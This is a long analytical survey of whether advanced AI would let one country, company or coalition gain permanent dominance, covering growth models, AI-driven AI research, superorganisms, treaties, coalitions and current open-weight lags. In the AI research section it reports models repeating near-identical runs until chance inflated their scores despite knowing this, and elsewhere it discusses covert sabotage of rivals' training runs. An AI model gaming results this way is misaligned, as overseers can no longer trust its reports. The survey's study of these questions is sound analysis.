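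Davidson is much more worried about copying. Followers can often adopt a technology more cheaply than the leader invented it, which is how Japan and China grew so quickly in the twentieth century. Keeping AI secret might not help much, because followers can take apart and study physical goods such as robots. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so American companies would compete to sell their AI's labor to, say, German manufacturers, which would then build the new robots in Germany. To prevent this, a government would have to block sales that its own companies badly wanted to make. Davidson thinks a bloc of allies might do so by extending today's export controls on chips, and so might a small group that had seized power, but he is unsure whether either would succeed.

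The members of a winning bloc would also have reason to worry. If 51 of 100 equal economies joined together and outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson replies that a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government can stop its regions from breaking away.

His second argument is that a country could pull far ahead by taking unclaimed resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that controlled the energy in the rest of the solar system would dwarf all the others. The argument fails if countries can claim space only in proportion to their economies, because a country with 60 percent of output would then get 60 percent of space. Davidson doesn't know whether the first country to get there could take nearly everything. But even a proportional division could make a temporary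 lead permanent. In the example above, the leader produces eleven-twelfths of total output at year 9.9. If the two countries divided the solar system in proportion to output that day, the leader could keep its eleven-twelfths long after the follower had caught up technologically.

Davidson thinks a single company could conceivably do this too, though it is unlikely. If it bought $1 trillion of machinery that could reproduce itself, nine doublings would give it $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion of physical capital in the rest of the world. If the company's monopoly on advanced AI lasted nine months, the machinery would have to double every month. Davidson at first thought this probably wouldn't happen soon after AGI, but later added that very rapid progress in AI software beforehand would make it more plausible.

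### Feedback loops that could make a lead permanent

Davidson's simple model treats output as a single quantity that feeds on itself. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, separates the feedback loops involved. Sytsma defines a *decisive economic advantage* as a situation in which an early lead keeps reinforcing itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance. The leader then has the capacity to dominate but might choose not to use it.

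The model has two blocs and follows the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they deploy it, and their computing hardware. It assumes that AI can fully replace human labor and that nobody loses control of it. There are three ways for a lead to become self-reinforcing:

- **Intelligence explosion:** better AI speeds up AI research, so the gap in quality widens by itself.
- **Development flywheel:** people use the leader's AI more, their use provides experience that improves it, and the improvement leads to more use.
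- **Hardware moat:** the leader spends its extra income on chips and data centers faster than the follower can, which leads to more use, better AI and more income.

Suppose hardware is plentiful and copying closes the gaps in quality and deployment at 20 percent a year each. The flywheel then widens the lead only if the strength of the effect of use on quality, multiplied by that of quality on use, is greater than 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. With strengths of 0.3 and 0.2, the product is 0.06, so the lead can grow even while rivals are constantly copying it.

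Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with randomly chosen values. The gap eventually closed in 20 to 24 percent of them. In 39 to 62 percent, the leader was at least 100 times as rich as the follower by year 20. Those ranges cover early leads of 3 to 24 months and different speeds of investment. A longer early lead made the final gap more extreme but had hardly any effect on how often the gap closed.

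These percentages depend on the inputs Sytsma chose and are not probabilities. Sytsma drew the yearly rate of change in the quality gap evenly from −0.30 to 0.50 and counted every positive value as an intelligence explosion, so five out of eight simulations assumed one from the start. The top of the range is based on *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), whose estimates imply that automating AI research could make software progress three to six times as fast. Sytsma assumed that a quarter of the extra speed would remain as a gap between the blocs after copying. If copying removed nearly all of the extra speed, far fewer simulations would diverge. Sytsma describes the results as a map of possible dynamics and does not claim to forecast.

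Of the simulations that reached the hundredfold gap, 96 percent included an intelligence explosion. Of the other 82 cases, 80 came from the hardware moat and only two from the flywheel. A shorter article by Sytsma, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to a hundredfold gap of about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one. Sytsma also let the follower respond once the leader was five times as rich, by restricting the leader's access to chips and slowing its research. The strongest version of this policy prevented the hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 percent of the cases with one.

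Even a model designed to find other routes to dominance depends mostly on the premises that AI will speed up AI research and that the leader will keep much of the benefit.

### Can AI do AI research?

AI already speeds up AI research considerably, but it can't yet do the whole job alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, two leading models, 3,000 hours of computing time each on specialized chips and asked them to invent a better way of training an AI. For comparison, Epoch AI used a method in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published this method too recently for either model to have seen it.

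GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced better scores, even though their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the results. Newer models that had probably learned about the human method during training still didn't match it, which suggests that carrying out an idea is also a bottleneck. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two case studies with a similar result. Agents had six days to answer the main question of an unpublished paper. They did all the engineering without help, but the original researchers rejected both answers.

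METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). AP (2026) reported that Anthropic is developing its AI about twice as quickly as it was a year earlier. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's range for the speed-up is roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and most of it is probably due to AI. METR found no bottleneck that would stop the speed-up from increasing. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully examine the reasoning.

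Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger boost to each researcher. Progress comes from better software and more computing power, so if only software has sped up, it must have sped up by more than a factor of two, perhaps by two to three. Software progress depends on labor and experiments. If the two matter equally, labor has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or about four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's estimate to around tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about twelvefold. If the speed-up compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

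These findings are compatible, because people and AI together can work much faster than people alone even if the AI would fail without them. The *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. But if researchers really get ten times as much done with AI, the laboratory may be close to Bostrom's crossover in the amount of work done, while people still provide most of the direction. Kokotajlo's median estimate for full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with him.

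All of this evidence is about the speed of an intelligence explosion, and some of it is also about scale. We can infer little from it about concentration, because METR studied only one company. Other laboratories also use AI to do research, and if they have sped up as much as Anthropic, a lead that used to last six months now lasts about three.

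## The view that AI removes the limits on how large one organization can grow

If no project gets a decisive lead, several powers could remain after advanced AI arrives. In the eleventh chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thinks a singleton could still form afterwards, and that it would continue "an apparent long-term trend toward larger scales of political integration" to its natural conclusion. The word "apparent" is more cautious than anything in his earlier papers, and he explains in an endnote why the trend is hard to measure. A hunter-gatherer tribe might unite a hundred people, and the largest states now unite more than a billion, a rise of seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten). About one more would cover everyone. But far fewer people were alive in the days of tribes, and a single tribe may have held as much as a thousandth of them. As a share of world population, the rise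 may be only two orders of magnitude.

Bostrom thinks the share is the better measure here. The remaining step is roughly sixfold on both measures. In orders of magnitude, that is about the last tenth of the total growth on the first measure and the last quarter on the second.

He then suggests that a singleton could form through a second technological breakthrough, organizations with fewer internal conflicts, or a treaty. The last two connect the historical argument to AI. Firms and nations gain from acting on a large scale, but they also face coordination costs, the resources spent getting many agents to act together. Wright's explanation of the trend is roughly that past technologies kept raising the gains from size. AI might raise those gains and also lower coordination costs.

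Bostrom admits that the changes could instead break up large units, and he doesn't try to work out which is likelier. He argues that greater uncertainty is itself a reason to think a singleton more likely, because AI could change a political order that now seems fixed. This argument works for someone who starts out thinking that unification is very unlikely, but not for someone who already thinks a singleton is more likely than not, as Bostrom did in 2006. The same uncertainty also raises the chance of fragmentation.

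### A second breakthrough

The first of these causes is again a decisive lead, but one gained later. Suppose the first superintelligences were whole brain emulations, which are computer models of particular human brains, detailed enough to think as those people do. Emulations working as researchers might later invent an AI that could improve itself. If two projects had become superintelligent three days apart, perhaps neither could overpower the other at first. But if their researchers worked a thousand times faster than people, three days would equal about eight years of human research. The leader could do five years of that research in under two days, before the follower had started on it.

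Bostrom points out that the advantage disappears if secrets spread faster as well. At a thousand times the speed, a secret that would now leak in a year would leak in about nine hours. So a breakthrough has to be fast compared with everything else, which gets harder as the world speeds up. Kokotajlo missed a similar point in his first argument about slow takeoffs and had to correct it.

Bostrom also speculates that a power with a decisive advantage would be more willing to use it by then. Its leaders would be superintelligent, or have superintelligent advisers, and so understand their options better. They might also have less to fear from retaliation. Digital minds can keep backups, so a counterattack that destroyed nine-tenths of a population wouldn't deter an attacker who could restore everyone soon afterwards. This would undermine nuclear deterrence only if the attacker's people were nearly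 all digital or its rulers didn't care about the rest, and only if the enemy couldn't find the backups.

Readers of the book disagreed about whether a second breakthrough would come. In the comments under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 17* (2015), a reading-group post on the opening of the chapter, one reader expected AI research to continue in a world of emulations, which might therefore not stay multipolar for long. Another thought that population growth and constant redistribution might leave nobody with enough spare capital for hard AI research. The second suggestion seems weak to the extent that governments can fund research by taxing poor populations. The Soviet Union, for example, built its atomic bomb within a few years of a famine.

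### Organizations whose members share a goal

Large human organizations lose a lot of money and effort because their members have goals of their own. Employees hide mistakes, managers enlarge their own departments, and owners hire supervisors and auditors to watch them. Carl Shulman, whose work Bostrom draws on, argued that brain emulations could avoid much of this loss. A group of copies of one emulation might care more about the group than about their own survival. Shulman called such a group a superorganism, and he expected competition to favor superorganisms because they would waste less effort on internal conflict.

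The size of the advantage would depend partly on the law. If nobody may delete an emulation without its consent, an employer of ordinary emulations has to support obsolete workers indefinitely, while the members of a superorganism delete themselves when they are no longer useful. If the law allows forced deletion, the advantage shrinks, although the employer would still have to overcome the workers' resistance. A superorganism is also limited to the talents of the person it was copied from. It could train one copy as an accountant and another as an electrical engineer, but the engineering training might not help much if the original person had no gift for it.

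In *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson describes Shulman's paper as an auxiliary argument for the belief that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world. The main argument is that one machine will suddenly become far more intelligent. Shulman's argument could hold even if the main one is wrong, because superorganisms could grow without any machine surging ahead.

Copying alone doesn't produce a common goal. In Bostrom's example, a selfish man called Bob has a copy who is just as selfish, so each cares about himself. A superorganism needs members who all want the same outcome, and creating them requires a partial solution to what Bostrom calls the control problem, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. A partial solution is enough because the makers only need to be able to give many agents the same goal, even if they can't instill any goal they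 like.

Bostrom compares the members of a superorganism to the cells of a body, and the history of cells suggests how far AIs might integrate. The distant ancestors of our cells lived alone, and each reproduced for itself. Neurons and liver cells are far more specialized than any bacterium, but they can't live independently, and only eggs and sperm start a new generation. AIs might go through a similar change and become parts of a *supermind*, a single system that starts, edits, merges and ends a vast number of subordinate minds. Separate organizations often exist because each is good at something different, but a supermind could contain all the specialists it needed. AIs would also have advantages that cells never had, such as exact copying and the ability to pass learned skills directly to one another.

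Bodies, though, must constantly suppress cells that go back to reproducing for themselves, as cancer cells do, and a supermind would need some equally constant way of keeping its subordinate minds loyal. The comparison with bodies also gives little support to the idea of a single winner. When cells joined into bodies, they produced millions of competing species, and single-celled life continued alongside them. A theory that explains why units grow therefore doesn't yet explain why only one would be left.

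The same techniques could make coercion much easier. Bostrom quotes Shulman's suggestion that a state could prepare one loyal emulation, check it carefully, and copy it billions of times to staff its army, police and bureaucracy, with as many as one official for every resident. To stop the copies from changing their minds, the state would replace each one with a fresh copy after a short period of work. Shulman notes that a government could use this system to enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction, protect a liberal constitution, or run an appalling and permanent tyranny.

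Staffing a state with loyal AI copies would help with the part of Bostrom's definition of a singleton that no government has ever met, the ability to prevent every internal threat. Copies serving as soldiers or provincial governors would not stage coups or declare independence. But this would make every state that adopted it more secure, including small ones, so the first effect could be several powers that are all very hard to overthrow. It might favor a singleton more slowly, by making mergers permanent. Large states have both absorbed their neighbors and broken apart. If they stopped breaking apart, even rare mergers would eventually leave only one.

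### Dai's argument about companies and countries

*AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai 2019) applies similar reasoning to ordinary economic competition. The argument requires only that copies of an AGI all reliably serve the same person. They don't have to be emulations or care about one another.

Dai, a cryptographer who often writes about AI, starts from the fact that larger companies have an advantage in many industries. They can spread fixed costs over more sales, and some products become more useful as more people use them. Mergers between monopolies in different industries can also benefit both owners and customers. Suppose one company has a monopoly on ore, which it mines for 20 a ton, and another has a monopoly on steel, which it makes from the ore at no further cost. If steel is priced at P, customers buy 100 − P tons. If the companies are separate, each adds its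 own profit margin. The most profitable ore price is 60, steel then sells for 80, and the companies make 1,200 in total. If they merge, the steelmaking side gets ore at cost, the most profitable steel price falls to 60, and the merged company makes 1,600.

In Dai's account, companies stop merging despite gains like these because coordination costs among people grow faster than the number of people involved. Bosses have to monitor their workers, workers spend effort on looking good, and departments withhold information from one another. All of these costs come from differences in values, so almost all of them would vanish in a company where every worker is an AGI that serves the chief executive, and the company could grow much bigger. Considering efficiency alone, Dai sees no reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't control the whole economy.

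Dai then extends the argument to countries. Some governments might foresee these gains, nationalize all productive resources, and put them under one AGI that answers to a supreme leader or a small group. Countries that refused would fall behind unless they had some other advantage. This could happen even in a slow takeoff in which every country got AGI at about the same time, so it doesn't depend on one project being ahead.

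A country can out-compete others without governing them. Today's richest countries have far out-produced the poorest for decades without taking away their independence. Dai's argument therefore needs a further step to reach a singleton, such as the unified country conquering the others or growing until it produces nearly everything, as in Davidson's model. The others might instead copy it, which would leave perhaps two hundred unified countries.

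### A model of the best size

A simple model shows how much difference cheaper coordination could make. Suppose each member of an organization is worth *a* more as a member than as an outside supplier, and coordination costs grow with the square of the number of members, because the number of pairs who may have to deal with one another grows that way. An organization of size *n* then yields *an* − *cn*², where *c* measures how costly coordination is. The yield is highest at *n* = *a*/(2*c*).

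If *a* is 100 and *c* is 0.05, the best size is 1,000 and the yield is 50,000. If AI cuts *c* to 0.005, the best size is 10,000 and the yield is 500,000. So a tenfold fall in coordination costs makes the best size ten times as large.

Dai's argument applies only to the part of *c* that comes from differences in values. Even perfectly loyal workers have to tell one another what they are doing, and somebody has to use all that information to decide what to do next. If differences in values cause 90 percent of coordination costs, removing them makes the best size ten times as large. If they cause half, the best size only doubles. Soviet planners had both kinds of problem. Factory managers misreported what they could produce, and even accurate reports would have required more calculation than the planners could handle. AGI would presumably also be much better at planning, but then the argument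 depends on its planning ability as well as on shared values.

The model also has a flaw that matters for the forecast. It finds the size at which one organization yields the most in total, not the size that competition would favor. Two organizations of 500 members would yield 37,500 each, or 75,000 together, compared with 50,000 for one organization of 1,000. In this model, smaller organizations always yield more per member, so nothing would make them merge.

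For size to be an advantage, the organization must have a fixed cost *F*, such as the cost of designing a chip, that stays the same however many members it has. The yield per member is then *a* − *cn* − *F*/*n*, which is highest when *n* is the square root of *F*/*c*. A tenfold fall in *c* therefore makes the best size only about 3.2 times as large, and a tenfold rise in size takes a hundredfold fall in *c*. If AI also made *F* ten times as large, a tenfold fall in *c* would be enough to make the best size grow tenfold.

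India, the most populous state, has about a sixth of the world's people. If that were the best size for a state today, coordination costs would have to fall about sixfold in the first version of the model, or 36-fold in the second, before the best size included everyone. Either seems possible if AI does even part of what Dai expects. But India's borders depend largely on how British rule ended in 1947, so its size is unlikely to be the most efficient one for a state. The calculation shows only that the last step, from the largest state to one that includes everyone, needn't be enormous.

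### Cheaper dealings with outsiders

The main objection to this view draws on the economist Ronald Coase's *The Nature of the Firm* (1937). Coase asked why companies exist when people could buy whatever they need from one another. He answered that using a market is costly, because people have to find out prices, negotiate, and write contracts. A company grows until organizing one more transaction inside it costs as much as making the same transaction on the market. Coase also noticed that most inventions change both costs. The telephone makes it easier to run a distant branch office, but also to order from a distant supplier, so it could make companies larger or smaller.

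AI should also make markets easier to use. An AI agent could compare thousands of suppliers, draft a contract in seconds, and check every delivery against it. In the model, this reduces *a*, because having someone as a member is worth less when outside suppliers are easy to deal with. The table applies the first version of the model to the numbers above.

| What AI does | *a* | *c* | Best size |
|---|---|---|---|
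| Nothing | 100 | 0.05 | 1,000 |
| Cuts *c* tenfold | 100 | 0.005 | 10,000 |
| Cuts both tenfold | 10 | 0.005 | 1,000 |
| Cuts *c* tenfold and *a* twentyfold | 5 | 0.005 | 500 |

A forecaster who looks only at what happens inside organizations will therefore overestimate their growth, and may even predict growth when organizations will shrink.

Dai doesn't discuss Coase, but the argument suggests a reply. Dealing with outsiders is costly largely because the two sides want different things. A better contract limits the damage a supplier can do, but the supplier would still like to charge more for less. Two copies of an AGI that serve the same person have no such conflict. AI would thus remove the main cause of these costs inside an organization, but only make them easier to manage in deals with outsiders. This is a decent reason to expect larger organizations, but it is far from conclusive,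 because the gap between the two costs could still become too small to matter. If an outside deal costs a hundredth of a cent and an inside one costs nothing, the saving gives organizations little reason to grow.

The reply is complicated by Dai's earlier suggestion that AIs with different goals could coordinate easily by merging their utility functions, the numerical scores that represent how much each AI wants each outcome. Two AIs might, for example, replace themselves with one successor that pursues a weighted mix of both sets of goals. That would make dealings between separate AIs far easier, as the objection holds, but the AIs would no longer be separate. So easier dealings with outsiders count against a singleton only if the parties can make reliable agreements and still keep their own goals and their freedom to act on them.

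### Treaties and enforcers

States deal with outsiders mostly through treaties. Bostrom thinks a treaty that resolved all the important problems of global coordination could produce a singleton almost immediately after superintelligence arrives. The gains would be very large, since the powers could avoid wars and arms races, take their time developing more advanced AI, and divide the resources of space without a scramble. Any agent that would be satisfied with a limited share should prefer a guaranteed one to a contest in which it might get nothing. But Bostrom points out that states already fail to secure many such gains, and he gives three reasons.

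One limit is the difficulty of monitoring. A state that gives up its nuclear weapons needs to know that its rival has done the same, but it may not want the rival's inspectors in its own factories. AI could make inspection much better, but it could also make cheating easier to hide, since digital minds can design a weapon without leaving much physical trace. Reliable lie detection would help, because inspectors could question the officials in charge. But Bostrom describes how a leader could evade it by ordering a secret program, telling subordinates to hide it from everyone including the leader, and then having the memory of the order erased. States might prevent this by agreeing to regular tests of whether their leaders intend to cheat, but the tests would have to begin before any leader had made such arrangements.

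Another obstacle is bargaining. If two people could make a dollar by cooperating but each insists on sixty cents, they will make nothing. Advanced AIs might be able to bind themselves irreversibly to a position and prove to others that they have done so. The first to announce that it is bound to reject anything less than 99 percent of the gains would leave the others to choose between 1 percent and nothing, unless they had already bound themselves to refuse unfair offers. Bostrom hopes that a shared sense of fairness would settle the matter. He sees no clear reason why haggling should long delay an agreement that will eventually be reached. If no agreement is reached, he expects some kind of fighting, which might leave one coalition in charge or go on forever without producing a singleton.

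The remaining obstacle is enforcement, which bears most directly on whether a treaty would create a singleton. Often the parties can enforce an agreement by threatening to leave it. Suppose two countries each gain 10 a year by limiting their fishing, and a country that cheated would make an extra 30 before the other noticed and stopped cooperating. After three years the cheating country has lost everything it gained, so a government that thinks further ahead than that will keep its word. But if cheating on an AI treaty gave one side a decisive strategic advantage, the other side's withdrawal wouldn't matter to it. Bostrom concludes that such a treaty needs an independent agency strong enough to enforce it against the signatories, and that this agency would in effect be a singleton. The parties could design the agency together, but they would have to be able to trust it.

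Most agreements that governments might actually reach on AI would fall far short of a singleton. Suppose the new talks between the United States and China led to a firm limit, enforced by inspections, on how capable either country's systems may become. The two governments would still be the highest authorities, and if one broke the limit, the other could only protest, retaliate or start building again. Because either side could abandon the agreement, it would not be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. Neither would a pact among AI companies, since they could also abandon it and would be subject to the laws of their own countries.

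A larger group of countries might be able to hold a single member to its promises by acting together against it. Two powers of similar strength can't do this to each other, so they would have to set up an enforcer stronger than either of them or make a commitment that neither could undo.

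## The view that several powers will remain

Countries could also act together against a leader that had signed no treaty. This would limit the leader's growth separately from the coordination costs that Dai describes. Ancient empires often broke apart from within. By the eighteenth century, the leading European states were much more stable at home, and rival alliances did more than revolts to keep any one of them from dominating the continent. An organization staffed by loyal AIs might avoid breaking apart from within but still face opposing alliances.

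### Threatened powers combine

*On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, a 2026 LessWrong post, applies this idea to AI. It responds to a public exchange between the investor Gavin Baker and two people at Anthropic, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The post asks whether superintelligence could make a company or country too powerful for any coalition of rivals to constrain. It calls the threshold beyond which power sustains itself "escape velocity". To become a hegemon, an actor has to pass this threshold before the others can recognize the threat, agree on a response and carry it out.

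The post's historical cases are Napoleon's France, the Third Reich and Imperial Japan. Each did well at first because it moved faster than its opponents could coordinate, and failed after its expansion slowed. Napoleon defeated Austria, Prussia and Russia between 1805 and 1807 without ever facing all three at full strength together. In 1813 all three fought him together, with British money, and he abdicated the next spring. The post's main example of rivals uniting is the alliance of the United States and the Soviet Union against Germany, since the two were ideological enemies and spent the following decades in the Cold War.

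That alliance also shows that coalitions can form late. The Soviet Union signed a pact with Germany in 1939 and changed sides only when Germany invaded it in 1941. The United States entered the war after Japan attacked it. These cases are good evidence that bitter rivals can combine, but weaker evidence that they will combine against a power that hasn't attacked them. A country that outgrew the others, as in Davidson's model, might never give them such a clear reason to unite. Coalitions also sometimes lose. The Chinese state of Qin had conquered all six of its rivals by 221 BC, although they had formed several alliances against it.

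The faster a leader's power grows, the less time its rivals have to form a coalition against it. Suppose a leader has 40 units of power and four rivals have 15 each. The leader can defeat any two of them, but together they have 60. If the leader's power doubles every ten years while theirs stays the same, it will take almost six years to reach 60. If it doubles every year, it will take seven months. A coalition that takes two years to form would be in time in the first case but much too late in the second.

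The post argues that a transition to superintelligence spread over ten years would be much less likely to produce a hegemon than a fast one. It predicts that the United States would become a hegemon if the transition were fast enough, and that a transition lasting decades would give China and the middle powers many chances to form a coalition. The coalition argument therefore depends on a fairly slow takeoff, and people who expect a fast one have no reason to be persuaded by it.

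A coalition also has to work well together. If the four rivals lose a third of their strength to disagreements, their 60 units are worth 40, and the leader is their equal from the start. AI could help, because negotiations between AIs would be quick. But one commenter under the post argues, much as Dai does, that AIs from one company can probably coordinate much better than AIs from different companies. If so, AI would help the coalition less than it helps the leader.

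Another commenter objects to the assumption that the hegemon would be a country, and thinks that in a fast transition it would more likely be the company that developed the AI, if the hegemon was human at all. The post describes a price war that Meta started, rival companies' joint support for open-weight models, and Anthropic's disputes with the American government as the first signs of resistance to Anthropic. The price war is poor evidence, since companies cut prices against any successful competitor. The disputes matter more, because a government has powers over a company inside its borders that no foreign coalition has.

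A coalition that stops a hegemon preserves a multipolar world only if it can break up afterwards. In January 1815, less than a year after Napoleon's abdication, Britain and Austria signed a secret treaty with defeated France against their own allies, Prussia and Russia. If powers could make the permanent commitments that Bostrom imagines, allies could not switch sides like this, and the winning coalition would become the next hegemon.

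### Hanson's reading of the long run

Robin Hanson also argues from history but draws a very different lesson from it than Bostrom does. In his view, the clearest long-term trend is that humanity has become vastly more capable at almost every task, as innovations accumulated first in genes and later in culture and tools.

By Hanson's figures, this growth has sped up sharply twice. The number of foragers doubled about every hundred thousand years, the number of farmers about every thousand, and in the industrial era the world economy has doubled about every fifteen years. The first change made growth about 100 times as fast, and the second about 67 times. Another change of that size would cut the doubling time to two or three months. He thinks such a change may come within a century or so, which means his case doesn't depend on slow growth. He expects the whole economy to speed up, and a single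 project growing much faster than the rest of the world would be a break with the past.

Hanson argues that to become a singleton, a project with a tiny share of the world's resources would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined, including everyone else working on AI. He compares the idea to what someone in the year 1000 might have imagined on hearing that a powerful thing called industry was coming and that it involved iron and coal. That person might have pictured one blacksmith forging an industry and then ordering the town to bow down, but industry took thousands of inventions by people in thousands of places. Hanson thinks intelligence is similar because it is a name for being good at many mental tasks, with no single place where one inventor could improve them all.

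Feedback alone doesn't let one project win. If better software makes it easier to write software, everybody who can buy the better software benefits. A project could refuse to sell, but then it would lose the income it needs to grow. Hanson thinks one project would win only if an advance were very large, improved abilities across the board, and stayed secret for a long time. Advances with even one of these features are rare.

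*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a LessWrong reply, asks what rule of inference lets Hanson extend his trend into the future. It gives the example that, to find out whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would kill all of humanity, one would work out the effects of the explosion and of losing the region around it. The objection is fair, and it applies equally to any forecaster who merely extends the integration trend. But Hanson does offer causes for his trend. He argues that innovations are small and numerous, that ideas spread, and that innovators need customers. His forecast therefore depends on whether these will still be true of AI.

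Hanson thought that a capable system would need thousands of good modules, and that software might take centuries to rival people. Both claims look weaker than he expected. A few companies now train general models at enormous expense, and one model can write code, prove theorems and draft contracts. A better training method improves many of a model's abilities at once, so one of the three conditions Hanson considered rare has become fairly common.

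Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's general index of capability, with Google's best model close behind. Progress in AI is therefore far more concentrated than industry ever was, but the leading companies still quickly copy or match one another.

Hanson adds that people already live among firms and governments that are more capable than any individual, and that law, competition and politics mostly keep these in check. This is true, but it depends on no single firm or government being stronger than all the others, and people disagree about whether the same will be true of AI.

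Hanson's trend can also coexist with Bostrom's. Growth can draw on inventors everywhere while the number of governments falls, and for long stretches of the past five thousand years both happened. Broad growth does not protect those who fall behind. Farmers displaced foragers from most of the world's good land, and industrial countries later conquered much of the rest of the world. In both cases there were many winners, who then competed with one another. Hanson's history is a reason to doubt a sudden takeover by one project, but it is very little evidence about whether states will slowly merge by agreement.

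### Why competition can preserve variety

Even long and brutal competition can leave many survivors. Evolution has produced millions of species, partly because of what biologists call frequency-dependent selection, in which the success of a strategy depends on how many others are using it. In the first half of the twentieth century, for example, banana exporters grew almost nothing but one variety, the Gros Michel. Its success made the plantations an ideal home for a fungus that could attack it, and growers eventually had to switch to another variety.

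The same thing could happen among AIs. Suppose they can use two strategies. The first earns 12 − 10*p*, where *p* is the share of AIs that use it, because rivals learn to exploit common strategies. The second always earns 6. The first earns almost 12 while it is rare, so it spreads. At a share of 60 percent both strategies earn 6, and above that the first earns less and its share falls. Stronger competition would make the first strategy reach 60 percent sooner but would not raise its share to 100 percent.

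The result changes if some general ability helps regardless of what others do. If greater intelligence adds 2 to whatever the first strategy earns, that strategy's share rises to 80 percent. If intelligence adds more than 4, the first strategy earns more than 6 even when everyone uses it, and the second dies out.

Humans are the usual example of such an ability. A person can't outrun a tiger or outfight a bear, but people invented cars and guns and now win nearly every contest with large animals that matters to them. If more intelligent AIs could beat less intelligent ones as reliably, in every niche, variety would not protect against a singleton.

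This condition is demanding because, at every level of intelligence, adding more would have to be a better use of chips and electricity than the alternatives. The more intelligent AI would also have to be able to carry out every strategy that the less intelligent one could, but some strategies depend on who is using them. A brilliant adviser to a president, for example, still can't sign a law. A company that owns the only good mine can stay rich for a long time even if its managers aren't very intelligent. Such advantages may not last forever, but they could last long enough for the less intelligent AIs to become more intelligent too.

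Variety among AIs doesn't guarantee several powers. One owner could fill every niche with its own specialists, as Bostrom's supermind would. Several powers will remain only if separate ownership has some benefit that a single owner can't reproduce internally. One possible benefit is exploration, because independent owners will try ideas that a central planner would reject. It is hard to say whether a superintelligent planner would still lack this benefit, since it might set up teams to disagree with it.

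### The American nuclear monopoly

The best-known case of a lead that did not become world rule is the American monopoly on atomic weapons, which lasted from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. The United States also had by far the largest economy in the world then. Yet in 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous atomic work under an international authority and eventually had the United States give up its bombs. The Soviet Union, which would have had to accept inspections first, refused. In 1948 Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin, and the Americans and their allies responded by flying in food and coal.

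One explanation for why the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to rule the world is that it could not have done so. It had only about a dozen bombs in 1947 and about fifty in 1948, its bombers needed bases near their targets, and the Soviet army might have overrun much of Western Europe in response. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argues more generally that oceans make it very hard for any state to conquer a great power on the other side. If this explanation is right, the monopoly was never a decisive strategic advantage, and forecasters can learn almost nothing from it about what an actor with such an advantage would do.

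The other explanation is that the United States could have done much more with its lead, but its leaders and voters didn't want to. Some people urged them to, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who thought the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control. Bostrom's reply, that the human reasons for restraint may not apply to an AI, is relevant only to this explanation.

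The reply is much weaker if people remain in charge of the leading AI, because their scruples and quarrels would remain too. But they would also be more tempted to stop their rivals than American leaders were in 1948, when the only sure way to stop the Soviet bomb was to start a war. A project with a large lead in AI might be able to ruin its rivals' training runs by breaking into their computers, perhaps without anyone noticing. A government that would never start a war to keep its monopoly might well agree to such sabotage.

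Both explanations are probably partly true, but historians can't tell which matters more because they can't test what would have happened in the 1940s with five hundred bombs. The episode does show that a country with a very large lead in the most important weapon of its time won't necessarily try to rule the world.

### How large the leads are in late 2026

One way to estimate the present leads is to compare closed models, whose developers sell access but keep the trained parameters, with open-weight ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open-weight model's score and finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched it. Epoch AI has made a similar comparison on its own general index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*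 estimate the gap in cybersecurity. An earlier LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, pooled 17 tests and separated those with public questions from those with private ones.

| Comparison with the best public closed models | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, December 3, 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
| Best American open-weight model, same day (Raschka) | 177 days |
| Average since January 2026, general index (Epoch AI) | About 4 months |
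| Cybersecurity, October 2026 (Barry) | 6–7 months |
| Cybersecurity, slightly older models (AISI) | 4–7 months |
| Public tests, earlier models (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4–6 months |
| Private tests, earlier models (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8–10 months |

The three-month figure depends partly on timing. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on November 4, and 93 days behind a month later simply because the month had passed. Open models lag further on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them to public tests, in which case the public scores overstate their ability.

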